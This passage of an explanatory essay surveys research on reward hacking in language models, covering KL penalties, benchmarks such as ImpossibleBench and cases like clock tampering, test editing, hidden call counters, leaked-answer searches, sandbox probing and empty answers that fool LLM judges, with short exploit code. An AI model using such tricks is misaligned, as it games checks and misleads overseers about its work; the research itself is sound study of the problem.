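|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with a penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Without a penalty, correct answers and hacks together made up about 95 percent of attempts, but accuracy was no lower than before. The hacks seem to have mostly replaced failures, as the formula predicts for problems where no honest solution competes with the hack.

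In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty removed the hacking but also most of the benefit of training, since accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model under all four prompts they tried. That benefit was already modest and uncertain. The 45.4 percent result has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and unpenalized training brought no gain without a system prompt.

The strength of the penalty is unclear. Zhao and colleagues give the weight as 0.05 in their setup but mention "increasing the weight" when explaining the result. If it was 0.05, the formula doesn't explain the absence of hacks. In the earlier experiment, the untrained model tried this exploit in 0.09 percent of attempts. Always using it would move the model 7 nats from its starting point, for a penalty of 0.35 points at that weight, while the exploit earns 3 points. GRPO rescales rewards, but not by enough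 to make the penalty outweigh the reward. It would therefore still be optimal to hack wherever the model can't solve the problem. In that case, the penalty must have kept the model from reaching that optimum in 200 updates, and a longer run might have ended differently.

The last row of the table shows a method that may avoid much of the trade-off. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under the programmer prompt, but penalized divergence only in the answers it gives with no system prompt. They call this persona-preserving regularization because they think a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. The method kept most of the gain in accuracy, and even at a penalty weight of 0.01, the hack rate under ordinary prompts was at most 0.7 percent.

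The method probably works by keeping the exploit rare. When Zhao and colleagues taught the same model to hack from written examples, so that it didn't have to discover the exploit, the method left the hack rate at 74 percent under the training prompt, although the rate fell from 70 to 11 percent under other prompts. They suggest that in reinforcement learning its penalty makes hacks less likely to appear in the rollouts, so training has little to reinforce. If so, the method could fail when the model already uses an exploit often, or in a run with many more attempts.

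Other ways of restricting training have the same trade-off. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that confines training to a limited number of directions. Allowing fewer directions suppresses hacking more strongly but may restrict learning too much. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, see the same trade-off in agents that aren't language models. Their alternative drops the reference policy and screens each new experience before the agent learns from it, but it needs a starting set of experiences free of hacks.

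### How current recipes loosen the penalty

Many developers have decided that the penalty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits when they train reasoning models. DAPO, an open training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The Allen Institute for AI also dropped it for Olmo 3, one of the models that learned to hack in Golechha and colleagues' experiments.

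DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with a penalty weight of only 0.001. By the formula, an exploit with a reward of 1 dominates the trained model's output if its base probability exceeds e^−1000, about one in 10⁴³⁴. Almost anything a person might write in a short program is more probable than that. At this weight the penalty may steady the training, but it doesn't outweigh the reward from an exploit.

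DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each stage of training between resets reaches its optimum, k stages multiply the original probabilities by exp(k·r(y)/β), as a single stage with weight β/k would. Ten stages at β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit to 99.8 percent, while a single stage would raise it to only about seven in a million. In experiments with a learned reward, however, training with resets gave better true results than one long stage at about the same measured reward. The formula can't explain this difference, so the path that training takes evidently matters too.

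Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training. By DeepSeek's figures, training R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to train the model it started from. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, the company put the computing budget for everything after pretraining at more than 10 percent of the budget for pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale".

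These figures don't measure how much the models changed, since a large run with small updates may change a model less than a small run with large ones. But a larger budget allows more rollouts in which an exploit can appear and more updates that can reinforce it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish, for their leading closed models, the KL weight, the total divergence or how much computing power each training stage used.

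### Whether hacking rises with more training

Hacking often rises within a single run on tasks with an open loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems with two loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. For each run, they recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A higher hack rate before training didn't reliably mean an earlier onset. The onset also depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems, and varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

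Their results fit the arithmetic of sampling in one respect, since hacking began sooner with more attempts per problem. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each problem. It learns from a few small runs how each update changes those chances. They used it to choose a better order for the same problems, and the real runs went 96.6 percent longer before hacking became dominant. Developers can therefore delay hacking considerably without changing the base policy or closing the loophole, though the delay helps only if training stops before hacking becomes dominant.

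Reinforcement learning also made cheating spread more from Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game to ordinary coding problems. Among Qwen3-8B's coding solutions that passed the visible tests, 3 percent cheated after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

A comparison of released models supports the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero the same multi-step tasks with tools, and R1-Zero hacked substantially more often. This comparison is closer to a real training run than an experiment on a small model with a planted loophole. However, DeepSeek developed both models from the same pretrained model and gave only V3 instruction tuning, so some of the difference may come from that tuning rather than from the amount of reinforcement learning.

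The control run by Khursheed and colleagues showed that more training doesn't necessarily lead to more hacking. With a learned reward model, quality usually improves and then declines as the model moves away from its base policy. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that a stronger KL penalty reduces the damage at a given distance from the base policy, but that the model may need more steps to get that far.

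Byrnes's prediction that bad behaviour will grow with the share of a model's abilities that comes from reinforcement learning therefore remains largely untested on frontier models. To test it, a developer would have to measure hack rates at regular points in a large training run, on a fixed set of tasks not used in training, and publish them with the model's divergence from the base policy. It would also have to report which loopholes it closed during the run, because closing loopholes can lower the hack rate without making the model less likely to exploit those that remain. No developer of a leading model appears to have published such measurements.

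## Special-cased tests and altered checks in reinforcement-trained models

Outsiders can't watch the leading developers train their models, but they can test the finished models. If human data kept language models from exploiting loopholes, the models should rarely special-case a test or alter a check, even after extensive reinforcement learning. Since 2024, several groups have looked for this behaviour and found many cases of it, at rates that vary widely with the task and the wording of the prompt.

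### The first reports

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild exploits lead to serious ones. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The model could earn reward by flattering a user's political views in an early task, and by altering a checklist to hide work it had not done in a later one. The researchers then gave it a task outside the series, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in fewer than 0.2 percent of about 33,000 trials, and a comparison model that had not been trained on the series never did.

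The model almost always ignored the reward code, even after a training series designed to lead to it. But a long training run can still include enough exceptions to reinforce.

A year later, cheating was common in some settings. METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of 128 attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It cheated in under 1 percent of more than 1,000 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that o3 might have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the full scoring code there.

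Some RE-Bench tasks reward fast programs, and one of the tricks was to tamper with the clock. In simplified form:

```python
import time
time.time = lambda: 0       # the clock now always reads zero
```

If the grader subtracts a start time from an end time, every program now seems to finish instantly. The problem continued after o3. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release and detected many cases of cheating.

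### A chess game with an ambiguous instruction

In the best-known demonstration, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models command-line access and told them to win as Black against a powerful chess engine. The models submitted moves by running a script that kept the position in a file, and some edited the file to give themselves a winning position. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without encouragement. Ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

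Critics objected that the prompt told the models to win rather than to play. They argued that when an instruction is vague, a model's failure to do what whoever wrote it had in mind reveals little about the model. Defenders of the study replied that specification gaming always starts from a badly specified task. In CoastRunners, for example, the score didn't reward the boat for finishing the race.

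The objection is a good one against the conclusion, drawn in some press coverage, that reasoning models are untrustworthy. It is weaker against the comparison with classical exploits, because those also came from poor specifications. It also doesn't explain why two groups of models responded differently to the same prompt. Reasoning training may have made the newer models more inclined to look for another way to win, but they were also better at using a command line, and the chess game can't separate the two explanations.

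### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed much of the ambiguity. They took tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for short programming problems and SWE-bench for repairs to real software projects. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a single test expects a wrong value. In the other, the original test stays and a second one demands a different result for the same input:

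```python
assert f(2) == 4        # original test
assert f(2) == 5        # added test
```

In the prompt, Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the written task where it disagreed with the tests, and not to modify the tests. An honest solution fails the tests, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate. For the software repairs, they ran both the known correct repair and an empty one against the altered tests, and removed any task that either passed.

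On repair tasks whose tests had one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. Models cheated much less on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of those with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, but the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

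Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats into four methods. A model could edit the tests, special-case their inputs, or return an object that claims to equal anything. It could also keep a hidden count, so that the same call gives different answers:

```python
calls = 0
def f(x):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return 4 if calls == 1 else 5
```

This function passes both of the contradictory tests above. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 percent of their cheats. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of theirs, although the prompt forbade it.

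Small changes to the instructions had large effects. The table covers tasks with contradictory tests. The strict prompt included an instruction to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. In the last two rows, the model could also end the task by calling for a human.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
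| Option to call for a human, repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call for a human, repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option had a much smaller effect on Opus 4.1. Giving models several attempts, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the repairs from 33 to 38 percent.

The critics of the chess study were therefore right that wording matters a great deal. But vague instructions can't explain all of the cheating, since GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the repairs even with a strict prompt, compared with 66 percent with a looser one.

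The models could read the tests, so they didn't have to discover an exploit by luck, and ImpossibleBench mainly tests whether a model uses a familiar exploit it can see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the ordinary versions and stopped models from editing the tests, though special-casing still worked.

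### Before and after reasoning training

These rates don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed. Pretraining and instruction tuning also shaped GPT-5 and the Claude models, and the developers haven't released matching versions trained without reinforcement learning. Outsiders can compare versions with and without it only for open-weight models.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models from before and after reasoning training. They built eight settings, most unrelated to code. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to share a link for rating its performance, but can leave it out when the customer is angry. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry task, one file that should contain an assignment is empty,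 and the grading code checks only that an answer exists in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that code and made up a summary of the missing article.

Specification gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms. At those rates, a model that had gamed 20 percent of its tasks would game between about 26 and 54 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the three settings that the researchers classed as coding, and 43 percent in the other five. This is consistent with reinforcement learning causing the increase, because all four reasoning models had trained on mathematics and code. It also suggests that gaming learned on one kind of task spreads to others, though much more weakly.

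The pairs are not perfectly matched. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differ in more than reinforcement learning, as V3 and R1-Zero did. The two Olmo 3 models are a closer match, since the second was trained directly from the first, and they showed the smallest increase, at 32 percent. But the first had already learned from the written reasoning of R1 and another reinforcement-trained model, and may have picked up some gaming from them. The training that produced the second also combined reinforcement learning with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

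Some of the increase reflects greater skill. The earlier models sometimes got stuck in the more complicated settings before they could cheat, so more capable models would exploit more loopholes even if they were no more inclined to cheat. This part of the increase still counts against the claim that language models rarely find loopholes, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning weakens a reluctance to cheat learned from human text.

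Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic traced special-casing by its closed model Claude Sonnet 3.7 at least partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded the behavior. According to the system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, these later models hard-coded answers about two-thirds less often than Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's internal tests. Developers can evidently reduce a known exploit substantially.

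Among the leading closed models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 least often. Yet Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70 percent of the ImpossibleBench repair tasks that contained one wrong value. A model can rank among the best behaved on one set of tasks and among the worst on another, so its hack rate means little without the name of the test.

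The researchers also varied how long the models reasoned. All six models gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. If cheating were an impulse that reflection corrects, longer reasoning should have reduced it. The pattern is less clear for the two Claude models, which gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced the gaming.

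### Answers left in the repository

Developers often build training tasks from the history of real software projects. They copy a project, reset it to the version before a bug fix, describe the bug to the agent, and reward the agent if hidden tests pass. Git, the version-tracking tool most projects use, doesn't immediately delete later versions after a reset. Unless the developers remove those versions, the real fix may still be on the disk, and the agent can find it with an ordinary command and copy it.

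Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, report in *MACO-RL* that agents took existing solutions during training. The agents were open Qwen models with 27 billion weights and were trained on a mixture of coding, command-line and office tasks. On one repair task, an agent used Git to retrieve the fix for Django, a popular web framework. In an environment called CodeWorld, where agents add features to existing projects, agents took the missing code from leftover build files and other old copies of it.

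In one early training run, agents recovered code in this way in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. From these two figures we can work out how well the exploit paid:

(42.84 / 12.33) ÷ (57.16 / 87.67) ≈ 5.3

An attempt that recovered existing code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Most of the tasks were very hard to solve honestly. In the team's screening, a similar Qwen model failed all eight attempts on 83 percent of them. Training therefore had few honest successes to reinforce instead of the exploit.

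The team then removed the leaks and protected the test files. It also had a cruder problem on the office tasks, where another language model did part of the grading and was too lenient. One attempt got full marks even though the software had rejected 90 badly formed tool calls over its 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 training attempts contained such errors, and the reward collapsed. Zhang and colleagues blame the lenient grading for letting the faulty behaviour persist, though this behaviour would not normally be called cheating.

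Models may keep looking for leaked answers even after the leak is closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The models had to produce a plan and couldn't edit anything. Gui had deleted all later versions from the Git history and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find.

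Nearly all the models searched for the answer on some tasks. They usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. Some searched the project's history for later versions, then Git's internal storage for deleted versions, and finally the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. While working on a bug in Linux's network code, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and wrote, "maybe the target commit exists in origin objects!" GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that the FFmpeg project had already fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out the fix by analysis.

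MiniMax M3.1 Flash made suspicious searches on nine of the last ten tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on only one, which was to repair a faulty build configuration. Gui accepts that searching the installed packages is normal engineering for that task. Claude Opus 4.8 made no suspicious searches on the other 19 tasks. Gui did not test OpenAI's models.

It is debatable how much of this is cheating. A programmer fixing an old Linux bug would sensibly check whether someone else had already fixed it. Gui partly allows for this by exempting routine browsing of the history and treating a search for later versions as the mildest offence. Searching through deleted objects or probing the sandbox's boundaries is harder to excuse, though it matters that Gui selected the tasks for their difficulty.

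Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, because the shortcut did earn rewards in MACO-RL. But Gui had no earlier versions of the nine models to compare them with. If Opus 4.8 also trained on repository tasks, as leading coding models generally do, its clean record would mean that such training doesn't necessarily leave a model with the habit.

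### Rates under temptation and in ordinary use

The chess game and ImpossibleBench are traps, in the sense that honest work there is almost certain to fail. Their rates apply only when a similar temptation is present:

cheating in ordinary use ≈ share of tasks with the temptation × cheating rate under temptation

If 2 percent of the tasks people give a coding agent had a faulty test, and the agent cheated on 76 percent of those, it would cheat on about 1.5 percent of its tasks overall. The 2 percent is only an illustration, but o3's cheating rate did vary widely between two sets of METR's tasks, from about 30 percent of attempts on one to under 1 percent on the other.

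Ordinary benchmarks can also contain exploits that nobody intended. Gui cites a report from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, that one leading model looked up the published fix instead of deriving it in most of the problems it solved. Its score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

Outsiders have little direct evidence about cheating in everyday use, and the evidence they have may understate the problem. A company would probably use another model as a monitor to find cheating in ordinary transcripts. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model write that it might be in an evaluation, but they could read only part of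 most closed models' reasoning. They also note that developers publish few details of their own evaluations, which makes the hack rates in system cards hard to check or compare.

Cheating has become common enough to affect how researchers measure ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose that in ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if the evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating. Whether the model has reached an eight-hour horizon therefore depends on how they score cheating. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol likewise depended on how it scored the model's cheating.

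The consequences can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

### Whether the models pursue reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks the evidence doesn't support the idea that models that alter their graders are seeking reward. In 2022 he argued that reinforcement learning would not produce systems whose main aim is reward itself, and he has since defended this claim against people who think reward hacking refutes it.

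Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to its tests. The other is reward optimization, where a model seeks the reward signal for its own sake and would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He regards nearly everything researchers have observed so far as specification gaming. He also cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, where the model could have rewritten its reward function but almost never did.

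A model's written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it values reward for its own sake. If it writes that a step will bring a higher reward, it may instead want the reward as a means to something else, be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating the way people write about AI. Turner proposes to test whether trained models value reward for its own sake by offering them a clear choice between reward and task completion in many different settings. To meet his standard, a model would have to choose reward more than 70 percent of the time without instructions or examples that taught it to, and also interfere with the reward signal itself.

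He has become less confident than he was in 2022. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training couldn't reinforce a desire for it. He now accepts that pretraining can supply both the idea of reward and the stereotype of an AI that seeks it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

The distinction is blurred in places, since a model that stops the clock to improve its measured speed is tampering with something very close to the reward. One answer is that the clock, like a camera, is an input to the score and not the score itself. Another commentator thinks that models like o3 do want to "solve the task", at least in coding, but in a sense closer to satisfying the grader than to doing what the user meant. That would be much narrower than wanting reward in general, but might be dangerous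 for similar reasons.

The comparison with classical exploits doesn't depend on whether the language model wants reward. Nothing suggests that the boat in CoastRunners had any concept of its score; training had reinforced its circling. A language model that special-cases tests because training reinforced the habit is a close parallel, and it counts against the argument from human data.

The motive matters more for predicting what a model will do next. A model that has only learned some tricks should cheat where those tricks apply, while a model that pursues reward would look for new exploits wherever it expected to be graded. The agents in Gui's sandbox kept trying new places after each search failed, which looks a little like pursuing reward, but a programmer's habit of looking for an existing fix, strengthened by training tasks where there often was one, would produce the same searches.

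## Whether the exploits are familiar cheating or something stranger

The models in Gui's sandbox searched the disk for a newer copy of the code, as a programmer stuck on an old Linux bug might well do. This fits the last of the four claims about human data, that language models exploit faulty rewards only in ways a person would.

### A criterion for non-human exploits

An exploit counts as non-human if competent people who wanted to cheat would not have listed it in advance, even after seeing the task and the grading code. Whether a reviewer who saw the answer would recognise it as cheating is a separate question that matters mainly for detection.

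The people listing exploits have to describe each one precisely enough for a colleague to carry it out, since everyone would list something as vague as "fool the grader." They also need to know the field, because few historians would think of adding a conftest.py file to a project, but someone who uses pytest every day might.

Hard-coded answers and edited tests are clearly human by this standard. So is the object that compares as equal to anything, because Python lets programmers define equality for new types of object. Reviewers can often recognise such cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, reports explicit cases from both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

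### An answer with nothing in it

Correct answers in mathematics or science can be written in many ways, so developers often use a language model as a judge instead of checking for an exact match. The judge reads the question, the submitted answer and a reference answer, then replies YES or NO, and a YES earns a reward of 1. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used such a judge and collapsed.

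Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. During the run, answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the model's divergence from the base policy surged. They then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. In 94 percent of cases its entire answer was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these empty answers correct.

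The exploits earned a reward because the judge wrongly accepted them. Across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the bare phrase "Thought process:" as an answer to between 67 and 91 percent of the questions in each set.

Training may have found the exploit through chance sampling. Solutions often begin with such a phrase, so a model only has to stop early. With four answers per question, one pass through the data gives 120,000 rollouts. If the model stopped right after the opening phrase once in 10,000 attempts, it would do so about 12 times in that pass.

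The exploit also works on almost every question, so each success makes the same few tokens more likely everywhere. If honest attempts are right 40 percent of the time and the empty answer passes 80 percent, the empty answer gets twice as much reward on average. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, as in this run, could hardly stop it. Ignoring how the algorithm rescales rewards, a gain of 0.4 points offsets the penalty on 40 nats of divergence, and raising an answer's probability from one in 10,000 to nearly 1 adds only about 9 nats.

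Other judges had the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on all five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average acceptance of empty answers | Highest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained against empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

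The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 88 percent to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51 to 5 percent on one set but only from 62 to 50 percent on the other. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts raised the rate on school arithmetic to 96 percent.

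Few people cheating in an exam would write only "Solution" and hand in the paper, so this exploit is non-human by the standard of most competent people. A reviewer would still recognise it at a glance. A specialist in automated judges might have tried it, because earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues had found that nonsense strings can score well with such judges.

Pretraining seems to have helped the model find the exploit, since the opening phrase is ordinary human text. It also kept the wording plain. Kwa and colleagues' search algorithm also found strings that fooled a learned grader, but the best one was so improbable that a language model would never sample it. Human data therefore seems to have affected which of a judge's errors the model could find during training, without preventing it from finding one that people would rarely think of.

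The problem was easy to fix once someone noticed it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from longer solutions, marked them wrong, and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judge, shown in the last row of the table, also rejected empty phrases that weren't among the added sentences.

### Text that gets worse as its score rises

Learned graders caused problems well before models reasoned at length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize text against a reward model for too long. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized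 language models from the GPT-3 series against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under both methods, the score from the small reward model went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

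best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

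Ordinary noise doesn't explain the decline in quality. Suppose the small model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then comes with half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline means that the errors follow some other pattern, and that optimization is finding answers where they are large.

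Starting from a larger language model did not reduce over-optimization. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty also gave no better gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. In Lambert's account of over-optimization, by contrast, a stronger penalty reduces the damage at a given divergence.

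The curves measure only how much two reward models disagree, so they can't show whether the exploits were strange. The text may just have become longer or more flattering. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as length, and people also pad their answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as its closest empirical precedent. Gao and colleagues' result is good evidence that starting from human text doesn't protect a learned reward from over-optimization, but only weak evidence for non-human exploits.

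### Errors in numerical graders

In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard code. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that an outside user had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* describes another test that showed a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up.

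Outside analysts traced the exploit to memory that still held an earlier result. Graphics software often reuses memory without clearing it, so a grader with this flaw might work roughly as follows:

```python
answer = reference(x)            # the correct result
saved = answer.cpu()             # the grader keeps a copy
del answer                       # and frees the original memory
output = torch.empty_like(saved, device="cuda")  # may be that same memory
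# a kernel that writes nothing can now appear to be correct
```

Such a kernel is also extremely fast because it does no work. An expert in graphics chips might have anticipated this exploit, since leftover data is a well-known source of bugs, but Sakana's engineers, who wrote the grader, evidently missed it. A reviewer could easily mistake the code for a real attempt with a bug in it, and it may have begun that way. Language models write plenty of faulty kernels, and a search that rewards speed will keep a faulty one if the grader accepts it.

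Other exploits in the same system were more familiar. Some kernels reportedly exploited a grader that tried only one set of inputs by filling the whole output with a constant, which is close to ordinary special-casing.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports more cases of this kind from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, a grader runs and scores each new version, and the next round starts from the better versions. The researchers applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems.

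In one problem, they wanted a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. Their grader estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. A much simpler example shows how this can happen:

```python
grid = [i / 100 for i in range(100)]

def f(x):                                   # true integral: 0
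    return 1 if x in grid else 0

estimate = sum(f(x) for x in grid) / 100    # estimated integral: 1.0
```

The function is nonzero only at the 100 points that the grader checks. Anyone trained in numerical analysis would identify this weakness in the grader, so the idea is human, even if nobody would write down the irregular function that AlphaEvolve found. You couldn't tell whether that function was a cheat by looking at it, because some of AlphaEvolve's genuine records are also highly irregular, including a step function with 50,000 parts. The impossible score was easier to recognise, since mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411.

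Georgiev and colleagues guarded against similar tricks in other problems. When they asked for cylinders that all touch one another, they accepted contacts only within a cube 100 units wide, so that nearly parallel cylinders couldn't pass because of rounding errors. For some problems they replaced ordinary computer arithmetic with exact fractions, which are slower but avoid rounding errors. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on problems whose solutions are mostly discrete objects that a program can check directly. It stresses that even for these problems, mathematicians have to design graders whose scores reflect the mathematics they intend.

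### What the strange cases have in common

The clearest common factor is the grader. The empty answers fooled a learned judge, and the stale memory and irregular functions fooled numerical checks. Programmers have written a lot about getting past unit tests, but nobody had a list of the phrases that Qwen2.5-72B would wrongly accept. If an exploit depends on an error that no person has described, a model can't have learned the exploit from human text and has to come across it on its own.

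A learned model in the grading process doesn't always lead to a strange exploit, though. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three guards, played by cheap language models, and prizes of up to $110 behind three doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average a little. AlphaEvolve then reached the full $110 with messages that manipulated the guards into abandoning their roles. People have used the same kind of trick on chatbots for years, so any competent human cheat would have thought of it.

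Trying many candidates doesn't by itself explain why some exploits are strange. The LeetCode runs sampled tens of thousands of attempts, and the exploit they produced was replacing run_tests(), which a programmer could easily have suggested. The number of candidates matters more when a search keeps only the best result. If each of 1,000 candidates has a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering a grader error that gives an impossible score, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. The search then selects that candidate, which may be worthless even if the candidates' average quality looks fine.

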